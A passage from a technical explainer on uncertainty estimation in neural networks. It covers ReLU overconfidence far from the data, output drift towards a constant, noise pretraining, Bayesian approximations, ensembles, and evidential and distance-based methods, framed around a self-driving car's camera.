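| Input | Confidence | Confidence with logits divided by 2 |
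|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| x = 5 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| x = 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.99995 |

If all the training examples lie between −2 and 2, the network is more confident at x = 5 than at any of them. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence at x = 5, but the confidence still reaches the old value of 0.99995 at x = 10. With a temperature of 100, it reaches that value at x = 500. Letting the network decline to answer when its confidence is low doesn't help either, because its confidence is highest on these distant inputs.

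In regression networks too, the predicted mean and every other output follow straight lines far along a ray. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) gives a related result for trained ReLU networks with many more weights than the data require. Their predictions converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin, and the paper concludes that such networks extrapolate poorly in most nonlinear tasks. The effect on stated uncertainty can be worse. Engineers often have the network output the logarithm of the variance to keep the variance positive. If that logarithm follows a downward line, the variance shrinks exponentially while the error of the mean may be growing.

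### Multiplied inputs and real ones

Hein and colleagues measured how far along the ray the effect begins. For each of their four image classifiers, they generated 10,000 images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values by larger and larger factors until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers.

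Most of the enlarged images aren't valid, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it guarantees nothing about any picture a camera can take. Even so, when Hein and colleagues moved the enlarged images back into the valid range, each of the four networks assigned a confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of them.

A more serious limit for the car at dusk is that unfamiliar images are rarely familiar ones with every pixel value multiplied by the same number. Fog reduces contrast, and a carriage puts new shapes on the road. The theorem is more relevant to inputs with no fixed maximum. If a rangefinder sends millimetres to a network trained on metres, every value is 1,000 times too large, and the faulty input lies on the ray from the origin through the correct one.

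The theorem doesn't cover vision transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. It also doesn't cover networks with layer normalisation, which divides a layer's values by their standard deviation and so largely cancels a change of scale.

### Networks that respond to distance

An older design, the radial basis function (RBF) network, becomes less confident as inputs move away from the training data. It compares the input with N stored training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and computes each logit as

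$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} c_{kl}\,\exp\bigl(-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2\bigr),$$

where the coefficients $c_{kl}$ are learned and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the influence of a stored input fades. Far from all of them, every term is close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, and softmax gives each class a probability of about 1/K.

Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training input. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their coefficients, and let A be the largest such total. Every class probability is then within $\varepsilon$ of 1/K whenever

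$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}.$$

With two classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, the confidence is at most 51% at any point more than 2.5 units from every training point.

This guarantee is only as good as its measure of distance. If we shift a photograph of an ordinary car a few pixels sideways, many individual pixels change a lot, so the shifted photograph can be far from the original by this measure. An RBF network working on raw pixels could be unsure about familiar objects for this reason. Hein and colleagues call it a very important open problem to prove a comparable result for a class of neural networks. (Averaging over the weights offers a partial repair, which the next section covers.)

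### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues concluded that no adjustment of a ReLU network's outputs could remove the problem, and they changed the training instead. They added a second term to the usual loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le 0.3}\; \log \max_k p_k(u)\Bigr]$$

The left-hand term is the usual loss. In the right-hand term, z is a noise image, and the maximum stands for the search described in the previous section, which finds a nearby image u with high confidence. Training then lowers the confidence on that image. Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, the other half were generated at random, and all of them were then smoothed. With $\lambda = 1$, noise made up half of every training batch.

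A simpler version skips the search and lowers confidence on the noise images themselves. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 network in the previous section was trained this way. The table shows the CIFAR-10 networks' error rates in the first row and their average confidence in the rows below. The optimised noise used for testing came from 200 search steps, whereas training used 40.

| | Ordinary training | Noise | Worst-case noise |
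|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on familiar images | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| Noise optimised for high confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

After training on plain noise, a network could still be highly confident on inputs close to each noise image. Adding the worst-case search removed that confidence. Neither version of the training changed the results for classrooms or CIFAR-100 photographs, and the theorem still applies to both. After worst-case training, the median multiple needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network and to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digit network, but it stayed at 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 network.

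Tang and colleagues included both versions in their 2026 comparison and reproduced only part of the original result. Worst-case training again lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on optimised noise to the minimum of 10.0%, but it lowered confidence on house numbers only from 84.2% to 82.2%. For the CIFAR-100 network, it raised confidence on house numbers from 48.3% to 62.9%. The large improvement on house numbers in the original experiment therefore probably depended on details of the network or its training.

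A network can also be trained for low confidence on real photographs instead of noise. In the same comparison, a method called outlier exposure did this with the CIFAR-10 network, using an auxiliary set of unrelated images. The network's confidence was then 56% on house numbers and 81% on CIFAR-100 photographs, but 91% on optimised noise.

Tang and colleagues' method creates images that lie between classes. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, first gives each training image a position in a compressed space. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible, then divides that space into cells, one for each training image. Where neighbouring cells belong to images with very different codes, the method blends the two codes and decodes the result into an image with features of both. The classifier learns to assign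 equal probability to every class for these blended images.

Of the methods compared, this one gave the network trained on CIFAR-10 the lowest confidence on house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs. On optimised noise it did worse than worst-case noise training, at 26.4%. An engineer choosing surrogate images for the car should therefore pick ones that resemble the unfamiliar objects expected on a road.

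### Outputs that drift towards a constant

The theorem describes confidence that rises with distance, but many experiments on real images find that it falls. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose a general pattern. As high-dimensional inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to approach a constant. The constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without looking at the input, which they call the optimal constant solution:

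$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $f$ is a single output used for all $N$ labels. For a classifier with the usual loss, the best constant is the frequency of each class in the training set. For a regression network that predicts a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of the training labels. A network trained on distances that average 30 metres with a standard deviation of 15 would drift towards those two numbers, whatever the true distance.

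Kang and colleagues call this constant the maximally cautious prediction, but it is cautious only when the classes are reasonably balanced. If 95% of the car's training images contained no pedestrian, the best constant would be 95% confidence that there is no pedestrian.

They tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text, using convolutional networks and a small language model. In most cases the shift left the labels valid, as when photographs became sketches, product pictures of furniture became clip art, or skin images came from patients in another country. They measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the shifted data from the training data. The average probability it gave to the correct source was 0.5 if the two were indistinguishable and 1 if they were easy to tell apart. They then measured the distance between the network's outputs and the best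 constant. Across the datasets and three different losses, the outputs were generally closer to the constant when the shift was larger.

For a classifier trained on balanced classes, a simpler explanation is that all the logits shrink towards zero. This would make the class probabilities equal, which is also the best constant prediction. The regression networks are evidence against this explanation, because their predicted variance rose as the inputs became less like the training data.

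One of the eight results is weaker than it looks. To amplify the shift in a set of product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average output towards the constant.

### How features shrink and biases take over

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how the layers process features, the values each layer receives from the previous one. After training, each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space. Suppose a layer multiplies the first of two features by 2 and the second by 0.1. A familiar input with features (3, 0) and an unfamiliar one with features (0, 3) both enter the layer with length 3, but the first leaves with length 6 and the second with length 0.3. Several such layers can reduce the signal to almost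 nothing, and the biases, which don't depend on the input, then dominate the output.

They checked this on rotated handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. As the shift grew, the product of weights and features in the later layers became smaller, and this effect strengthened with depth. A smaller share of each feature vector also lay in the directions that the next layer amplified. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, the output of the rest of the network closely matched the best constant. A larger network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly on sketches and artistic renditions, as did smaller networks with and without normalisation layers.

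Their mathematical analysis covers deep ReLU networks with two classes and no biases, trained by infinitely small gradient steps. As these networks become deeper and wider, each layer's weights come to respond almost entirely to a single direction. If an input's features have little component in that direction at even one layer, the final output is small. If a bias is added to the last layer, it is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples that the network classifies by the narrowest margin. The bias therefore approximates the best constant output only if those examples have roughly the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

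The exceptions fit the mechanism. When Kang and colleagues altered digits adversarially, changing pixels in the direction that most increases the loss, the features grew longer instead of shorter and the outputs moved away from the constant. When they blurred photographs of faces, a network's age estimates drifted towards the constant. When they scattered extreme pixel values over the faces instead, the features grew and the predicted ages rose. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, though they didn't test this.

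They also used the drift to make a network more cautious. In their task, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and declining to answer scored 0. They trained a network to predict the score of each action and chose the action with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for naming any given class and 0 for declining. A network whose predictions drift towards these constants should decline more often, and theirs did as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier never declined and scored much lower on shifted data.

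That comparison overstates the new method's advantage. Under these rules, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds 80%, so an engineer could make an ordinary classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below 80%. Kang and colleagues don't claim to have the best method for declining, but their experiment shows that the choice of training loss affects what a network does when it has little useful signal.

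### When each account applies

A single network can satisfy both theorems, because Kang and colleagues study new directions among inputs of length at most 1, while Hein and colleagues fix a direction and let the length grow. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies the output by t. Suppose an unfamiliar image produces two logits that differ by 0.1, which gives a confidence of 52%. Multiplying the pixels by 100 raises the difference to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%.

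For inputs with no natural limit, such as prices or sensor readings in the wrong units, the ray argument predicts confidence better, and the engineer should check the range of the inputs before trusting the network's confidence. For photographs, confidence depends mainly on whether the image contains features that the network's weights amplify. Blur removes such features and usually lowers confidence. An attacker can add them deliberately. New objects can also have them by chance, which may be why the digit network in the previous section was far more confident about handwritten letters than about noise. By that reasoning, a horse-drawn carriage is a difficult case for the car because it has wheels and stands on a road.

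Even when confidence drifts towards the constant, it may not drift far enough. On house numbers, the confidence of Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network moved in the direction Kang and colleagues predict, but less than a fifth of the way to 10%, the best constant prediction for ten balanced classes. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet characterise when the drift will occur or how strong it will be, so it isn't safe to rely on the drift without testing.

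### Confidence before any training

Both accounts start from a trained network, but Cheon and Paik (2024) argue in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* that overconfidence begins earlier, with the random weights from which training normally starts. According to a KAIST press release, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study online in April 2026 under a different title.

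An untrained network's random weights produce unequal logits, and softmax then gives the class with the largest logit a probability above chance. If one of ten logits is 2 higher than the other nine, and those nine are equal, the confidence is 45%, although an untrained network is right only about 10% of the time. Cheon and Paik measured above-chance confidence in untrained networks on both random noise and real photographs.

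Their remedy is a brief warm-up before ordinary training. At each step they generate new noise images and give them random labels. The network can't learn to predict these labels, and it can't memorise them because they keep changing. It can lower its loss only by predicting closer to 10% for every class, the best constant for random labels. After the warm-up, its confidence on photographs it had never been trained on was also close to 10%.

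Cheon and Paik then trained the networks on between 500 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared them with networks that had skipped the warm-up. All were small networks with two to six layers and no convolutions. Without the warm-up, calibration error was largest for deep networks with little training data. The warm-up reduced the error at every combination of depth and dataset size, and reduced it most where it had been largest. For six-layer networks trained on 4,000 images, the remaining difference between average confidence and accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero across ten networks. The warm-up also raised accuracy. On unfamiliar images of house numbers, the warmed-up networks were less confident, and their confidence better separated these images from familiar ones.

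In their preprint, Cheon and Paik call random initialisation "the underlying cause" of miscalibration, but it can't be the only cause, because networks with the same kind of random start were much better calibrated when they had more training data. The warm-up doesn't change the network's architecture, so the ray theorem still applies to a warmed-up ReLU network. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used simple tasks and small networks. Their only unfamiliar inputs were house numbers, which several other methods also handle better than photographs of similar objects.

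Earlier evidence also suggests that the starting weights matter. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) compared networks trained from random weights with networks pretrained on another large image collection. Pretraining at least halved a measure of calibration error similar to the ECE on every dataset tested. But pretrained weights also contain useful information about images, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting point. The noise warm-up isolates it better, since a network learns nothing about photographs from random noise.

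For the car, the warm-up would be easy to try on a network trained from scratch with few images. Its value is less clear if the engineer starts from a pretrained network, where often only the new final layer has random weights. Cheon and Paik did not test the warm-up on pretrained networks.

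## Choosing a method for the uncertainty in the weights

Training a network to give low confidence on surrogate images works best for inputs that resemble those images, and an engineer can't foresee everything the car will meet. Averaging over the weights needs no examples of unfamiliar objects, because it lowers confidence wherever the plausible networks disagree. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a deep network, so the engineer has to choose which networks to average and consider how closely their disagreement matches that of the full posterior.

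### Sampling the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the exact average. It belongs to a family of sampling algorithms that need only a function proportional to the distribution they sample from, as *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains. The likelihood multiplied by the prior is such a function, so HMC doesn't need the denominator that makes Bayes' rule intractable.

HMC treats a setting of the weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is lowest where the posterior is highest. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps using the gradient of the surface, and accepts or rejects the end point. The rejections correct for the error from taking finite steps. After enough iterations, the particle's positions are samples from the posterior. To make a prediction, the engineer runs the network with each sampled setting and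 averages the outputs.

Every step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needs a gradient over the whole training set. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work over 512 of Google's machine-learning chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Larger steps reduce the computation, but making them 50 times larger lowered the average probability of accepting an end point from 72% to 12.5%. They offer HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and don't propose deploying it.

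On familiar data, the HMC networks outperformed both ordinary training and ensembles, but HMC isn't quite an exact reference. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, pooling separate runs gave little more spread than a single run, but the distributions of some individual weights clearly differed between runs.

### Cheaper approximations

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The engineer picks a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians with a separate mean and variance for each weight and no correlations. Training then looks for the member $q$ of that family that is closest to the posterior, which amounts to minimising

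$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[-\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] + \text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr).$$

The left-hand term is the usual loss, averaged over weights drawn from $q$. The right-hand term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. As Gillis and Trappenberg note, storing a variance for each weight doubles the number of learned parameters, and each prediction requires several runs with different weights.

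The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the weights of a trained network and takes the covariance from the curvature of the loss. This loss is summed over the training examples and includes the penalty that represents the prior. If the loss near one weight's trained value $w^*$ rises as $h(w-w^*)^2/2$, the variance for that weight is $1/h$, so the faster the loss rises, the less uncertain the weight is. For a million weights, the full covariance matrix would have $10^{12}$ entries, so engineers keep only the diagonal, use a compact approximation called Kronecker factoring, or apply the method to the last layer alone.

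Dropout switches off a random subset of units at each training step to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at test time, runs the network several times and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) compared methods for driving tasks and rated dropout's calibration as fair and its memory use as low. A network that already has dropout needs no changes. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, one drawback is that the dropout rate controls both the strength of the regularisation and the size of the stated uncertainty, so choosing the rate for accuracy also sets the uncertainty.

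A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting weights. Suppose five such networks predict that the car ahead is 28, 30, 30, 31 and 41 metres away, each with a variance of 4. The ensemble's prediction is the average, 32 metres. Its variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the five predictions, or 4 + 21.2 = 25.2. The standard deviation is then about 5 metres, compared with 2 metres for each network alone.

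Arnez and colleagues rated ensembles as well calibrated but demanding in compute and memory. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard, but add that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated, and that much of it comes from using several times the compute. Attempts to get the same benefit from shared weights have had mixed success. In BatchEnsemble, each member rescales one shared set of weights using a few parameters of its own, but the members end up nearly identical, so their predictions differ little.

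### How Gaussian weights limit confidence far away

A ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves outward along almost any ray. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that, for networks with two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps this confidence below a limit that is less than 100%.

Such a network needs only one logit, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. With Gaussian weights, the logit has a mean $m$ and a variance $v$. Replacing the logistic curve by the similar-looking cumulative curve of a Gaussian, known as the probit function, gives a simple approximation for the averaged probability:

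$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Far along a ray, the mean logit grows in proportion to the distance $d$. Its standard deviation does too, because the uncertain weights multiply features that grow with $d$. If the mean is $2d$ and the variance is $s^2d^2$, the confidence is approximately $\sigma\bigl(2d/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2d^2/8}\bigr)$. For large $d$, the 1 becomes negligible and $d$ cancels, so the confidence approaches $\sigma\bigl(2/(s\sqrt{\pi/8})\bigr)$.

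| Distance | Fixed weights | s = 1 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| d = 5 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

The limit has a simple interpretation. Far from the data, almost every setting of the weights gives nearly 100% to one class or the other. The averaged probability is then just the share of settings that favour the first class, which is 97.7% for s = 1 and 69.1% for s = 4. (The 0.96 in the table is slightly lower because the formula is approximate.)

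For a Gaussian over the last layer only, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Kristiadi and colleagues show that the confidence in the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right).$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain. They prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the layers. Both bounds are below 1, but they can be far from 0.5. If the data determine the weights very precisely in even one direction, $\lambda_{\min}$ is tiny and the bound is so close to 1 that it barely limits the confidence.

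Choosing a prior with a larger variance lowers the confidence, but it does so on familiar inputs too, as the table shows at d = 1. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose a prior variance that balanced performance on familiar images against low confidence on random noise. They then tested several Laplace approximations on networks with ten classes, which their proofs don't cover. The table gives average confidence. For the far-away noise, they multiplied every pixel value in the noise images by 2,000.

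| Training set and test inputs | Ordinary network | Last layer only | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: familiar | 99.2% | 98.4% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Digits: far-away noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10: familiar | 97.1% | 92.8% | 88.4% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10: house numbers | 62.5% | 45.9% | 43.3% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10: far-away noise | 98.7% | 17.4% | 60.7% | 61.8% |

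The last-layer method is attractive because fitting it to the trained CIFAR-10 network took only 23 seconds. It nearly eliminated that network's overconfidence on noise far from the training data, but it did not help the digit network, whose confidence stayed at 99.9%. Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods did well on such noise, which is hard to reconcile with the digit result. The noise tests also somewhat favour their methods, since they used noise to choose the prior variance.

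Images of house numbers are the fairer test. Confidence on them fell by 17 to 20 points, but the AUROC for separating them from familiar images barely changed. It was 0.958 for the ordinary network, 0.964 for the last-layer method, and 0.948 for Kronecker factoring. These methods would do little for an engineer who only wants to flag unfamiliar images.

### Why common approximations understate uncertainty

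Assuming that weights are independent can remove most of the uncertainty where the data constrain the weights least. Suppose the true posterior for two weights is Gaussian, with a variance of 1 for each and a correlation of 0.9. The closest Gaussian without correlations, by the measure that variational inference uses, has a variance of $1-0.9^2 = 0.19$ for each. For an input that makes the output equal to $w_1 + w_2$, which the data constrain loosely, the true variance is 3.8 but the approximate one is 0.38. For an input that makes it $w_1 - w_2$, which the data constrain more tightly, the true variance is only 0.2, while the approximate one is still 0.38.

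The same assumption causes trouble in the gap between two clusters of training data. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and no output bias:

$$f(x) = w_1\,\text{ReLU}(x+1) + w_2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$$

Suppose all the training examples lie at x = −1 and x = 1. The output at −1 is zero for any weights, and the output at 1 is $2w_1 + w_2$, so the data determine $2w_1 + w_2$ but not $w_1$. If $w_1$ rises by 1 and $w_2$ falls by 2, the fit stays the same, but the output at x = 0, which is $w_1$, rises by 1. So the true posterior is rightly uncertain in the middle of the gap.

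With independent weights of variance $v_1$ and $v_2$, the output has variance $4v_1 + v_2$ at x = 1 and $v_1$ at x = 0. The variance in the gap cannot exceed a quarter of the variance at the training data, so an approximation that fits the data closely must also be confident in the gap. In any network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, fixed hidden weights and independent Gaussian output weights, the variance between two points cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points, because each unit's contribution to the variance is a convex function of the input. Deeper networks can exceed this limit in principle, because their features are no longer convex functions of the input.

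For the car, clear daylight and street-lit night might be two such clusters, with dusk in between. A method that becomes uncertain only outside the range of its training data would stay confident at dusk.

The posterior of a large network has many separate peaks, or modes, but many approximations describe only one. A Gaussian centred on one trained network has this limitation, and so does dropout. The members of a deep ensemble start from different random weights and usually end up in different modes. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this is the accepted explanation for the success of ensembles.

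Comparisons with HMC provide some support. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles matched HMC's predictions more closely than standard variational inference did. But a single HMC run covered nearly the same range of predictions as several runs, which suggests that the good regions are better connected than the picture of isolated peaks implies. Even if they are connected, a Gaussian around one network may miss most of the posterior, since a long, winding region is no easier to cover than several separate ones.

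### When a more faithful posterior does worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that better sampling of the weights can do considerable harm, so understated uncertainty is not the only problem. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, a network sampled with HMC was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained one. On heavily pixelated versions of these images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

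Their explanation starts with the corner pixels in the standard set of handwritten digits, which are black in every image and so have the value zero. The first-layer weights attached to these pixels always multiply zero, so they don't affect the fit. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior, and HMC correctly draws them at random from it. Ordinary training instead pushes them towards zero, because it penalises large weights.

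The difference causes harm only when a test image has light pixels in the corners. These pixels have no effect on the ordinary network, but each sampled network multiplies them by random weights. If 100 of them change from 0 to 1 and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, every hidden unit in the first layer receives noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Any linear dependency among the inputs leaves some combination of weights unconstrained by the training data, and pixels that are always black are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, only the sum of their weights affects the fit, and the difference between the weights stays as random as it was under the prior. On the car, the camera's housing might put a black border around every training image. If a replacement camera had a slightly different housing, some of those border pixels would no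 longer be black, and their unconstrained weights would affect the network's output.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights a low variance in directions along which the training images don't vary. The sampled weights in those directions then stay close to zero, much as they do in ordinary training. A second prior constrains the sum of the weights. Brightening every pixel by an amount b changes a unit's input by b times the sum of its weights, so keeping the sum small makes the network less sensitive to brightness. Izmailov and colleagues report that each prior improved robustness. Neither prior helps with shifts that have other causes, and the engineer has to choose the prior based on the training images.

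The problem also occurred on foggy images of digits, where one of their Bayesian networks did no better than guessing while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. The ensemble largely avoids this problem because each member is an ordinary network in which training has pushed the unused weights towards zero. On a different collection of natural photographs, the Bayesian networks beat a single ordinary network but not the ensemble.

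These figures measure accuracy, not the ability to spot unfamiliar inputs. In their earlier paper, Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC was good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs despite its poor accuracy under shift. Both results may arise because random weights make the sampled networks disagree about anything new. This disagreement is useful for the carriage, where every available answer is wrong, but it lowers accuracy on a car in fog, which the ordinary network might have classified correctly.

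### Ensembles and dropout far from the data

Kristiadi and colleagues' bound applies to Gaussian weights, so it does not cover ensembles or dropout. Far along a ray, each member of a ReLU ensemble assigns almost 100% probability to some class, and training does not force the members to disagree. With two classes and five members, the averaged confidence is near 100% if all members favour the same class, and near 80% if one favours the other class.

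Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (August 2025), tested how often they do. They used two artificial datasets of points in a plane, each belonging to one of two overlapping classes. Most points lie within about 20 or 30 units of the centre. They compared four kinds of neural network (a deep ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout and an evidential network, described below) with two methods that don't use neural networks.

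All six were reasonably well calibrated on familiar points. At 700 to 1,000 units from the centre, most of the ReLU networks gave one class a probability of about 100%, with almost no estimated uncertainty. The evidential network was a partial exception, because its probability on one of the datasets was very noisy and averaged about 90%. More training data made no difference. A Gaussian process, which models the unknown function directly and assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs, stayed at about 50%, with high estimated uncertainty.

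The networks' high confidence was sometimes correct. In the outer part of the second dataset, their probabilities almost exactly matched the true ones, while those of the Gaussian process were too close to 50%. The networks happened to extrapolate in the right direction. But their outputs gave no sign that they were extrapolating, and in the outer part of the first dataset their probabilities were wrong.

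Grefsrud and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with tanh, a bounded activation function, but uncertainty then rose away from the data only in some cases. They caution against generalising beyond their toy datasets, and they didn't test Laplace approximations, variational inference or HMC, so their results don't contradict those of Kristiadi and colleagues. Their results also don't show that a Gaussian process would work for the car's camera. A standard Gaussian process compares inputs by distance, so on raw pixels it would have the same weakness as the RBF network in the previous section.

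### Uncertainty from a single pass

Some methods avoid averaging altogether. One group measures how far an input is from the training data, using features from a late layer instead of raw pixels. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) compares these features with a learned centre for each class. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training features, then treats low density as a sign of unfamiliarity and high softmax entropy as a sign of ambiguity. The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

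All of these depend on features that preserve differences between inputs. Training a network to separate cars, vans and pedestrians doesn't require it to keep a carriage distinct from a van. If the earlier layers give the two nearly identical features, no calculation in the last layer can recover the difference. A last-layer Laplace approximation has the same limitation. To help keep distant inputs distant, SNGP restricts how much each layer can stretch its input. DUQ penalises the network during training if its output doesn't respond to changes in the input.

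Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ and DDU as comparable to deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images on standard tests, with a fraction of the computation. They also cite a warning by Postels and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, that the reliability of such estimates is sensitive to architecture and training. A good published result is therefore weak evidence about a different network, so engineers have to repeat the test on their own networks.

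Evidential networks take another route. They output the parameters of a distribution over the class probabilities, which they derive from an amount of "evidence" for each class. With two classes and evidence $e_1$ and $e_2$, the usual version gives

$$p_1 = \frac{e_1+1}{e_1+e_2+2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation of } p_1 = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{e_1+e_2+3}}.$$

With zero evidence for both classes, the predicted probability is 50% with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. With evidence of 50 for each class, the probability is still 50%, but the standard deviation is 5 points. In principle, a single forward pass can therefore distinguish an unfamiliar carriage from a familiar but ambiguous shape at the kerb.

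The labels don't determine the amount of evidence. The probability of a label depends only on $p_1$, and doubling both $e_1+1$ and $e_2+1$ leaves $p_1$ unchanged. An additional term in the loss has to set the amount of evidence, and Gillis and Trappenberg list sensitivity to that term among the known weaknesses of the approach. This may be why the evidential uncertainty in Grefsrud and colleagues' experiments rose as they added training data, when it should have fallen. They also tested two identical classes, for which 50% was the right answer everywhere. With some settings, the evidential network's prediction far from the data was 50%, but its estimate of the uncertainty in that figure was almost zero.

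Evidential networks also tend to be overconfident far from the training data, and two later designs try to address this. Prior networks include unfamiliar examples in training, so their success depends on how well those examples match the inputs the system later receives. Posterior networks fit a density model to the features and assign little evidence where the density is low. They need no unfamiliar examples, but like the distance-based methods, they can only be as good as the features. In both designs, labels alone still do not determine the scale of the evidence.

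### Matching the method to the problem

A deep ensemble is the safest default for fog and other shifts that leave the labels valid, if the car's computer can run several networks in time (the subject of the next section). It has the best record under covariate shift and avoids the failure that Izmailov and colleagues found in HMC. It gives no guarantee for inputs far outside the normal range, so the engineer still needs the range check from the previous section.

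If the engineer has one trained network and can't retrain it, a last-layer Laplace approximation takes little enough computation to try. It may reduce extreme confidence, but it probably won't make carriages much easier to detect. A distance-based method looks more promising for detecting them, provided it passes a test with unfamiliar objects on real roads.

The table gives the computation needed for training as a multiple of ordinary training, where M is the number of networks in an ensemble and S is the number of samples. The computation figures and most of the comparisons of detection come from Gillis and Trappenberg, who call their ratings indicative because the underlying studies used different networks and data.

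| Method | Training cost | Passes at test time | Behaviour under shift and on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Very high | S | Detects unfamiliar inputs well, but can lose much more accuracy under covariate shift than ordinary training |
| Variational Gaussian | About 2× | S | Detects unfamiliar inputs better than softmax confidence does, but less well than an ensemble |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1× | S | Similar to a variational Gaussian; near-certain far from the data in Grefsrud and colleagues' test |
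| Deep ensemble | M× | M | Degrades most gracefully under covariate shift; also near-certain far from the data in that test |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1×, plus a short fit afterwards | 1 | Confidence has a limit below 100% far away with two classes; detection close to that of softmax confidence |
| Distance-based (DUQ, DDU, SNGP) | 1×, plus constraints on the features | 1 | Detection close to or level with an ensemble on standard tests, but sensitive to architecture and training |
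| Evidential | 1× | 1 | Overconfident far from the data unless training adds unfamiliar examples or a density model |

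## Fitting repeated sampling into a real-time deadline

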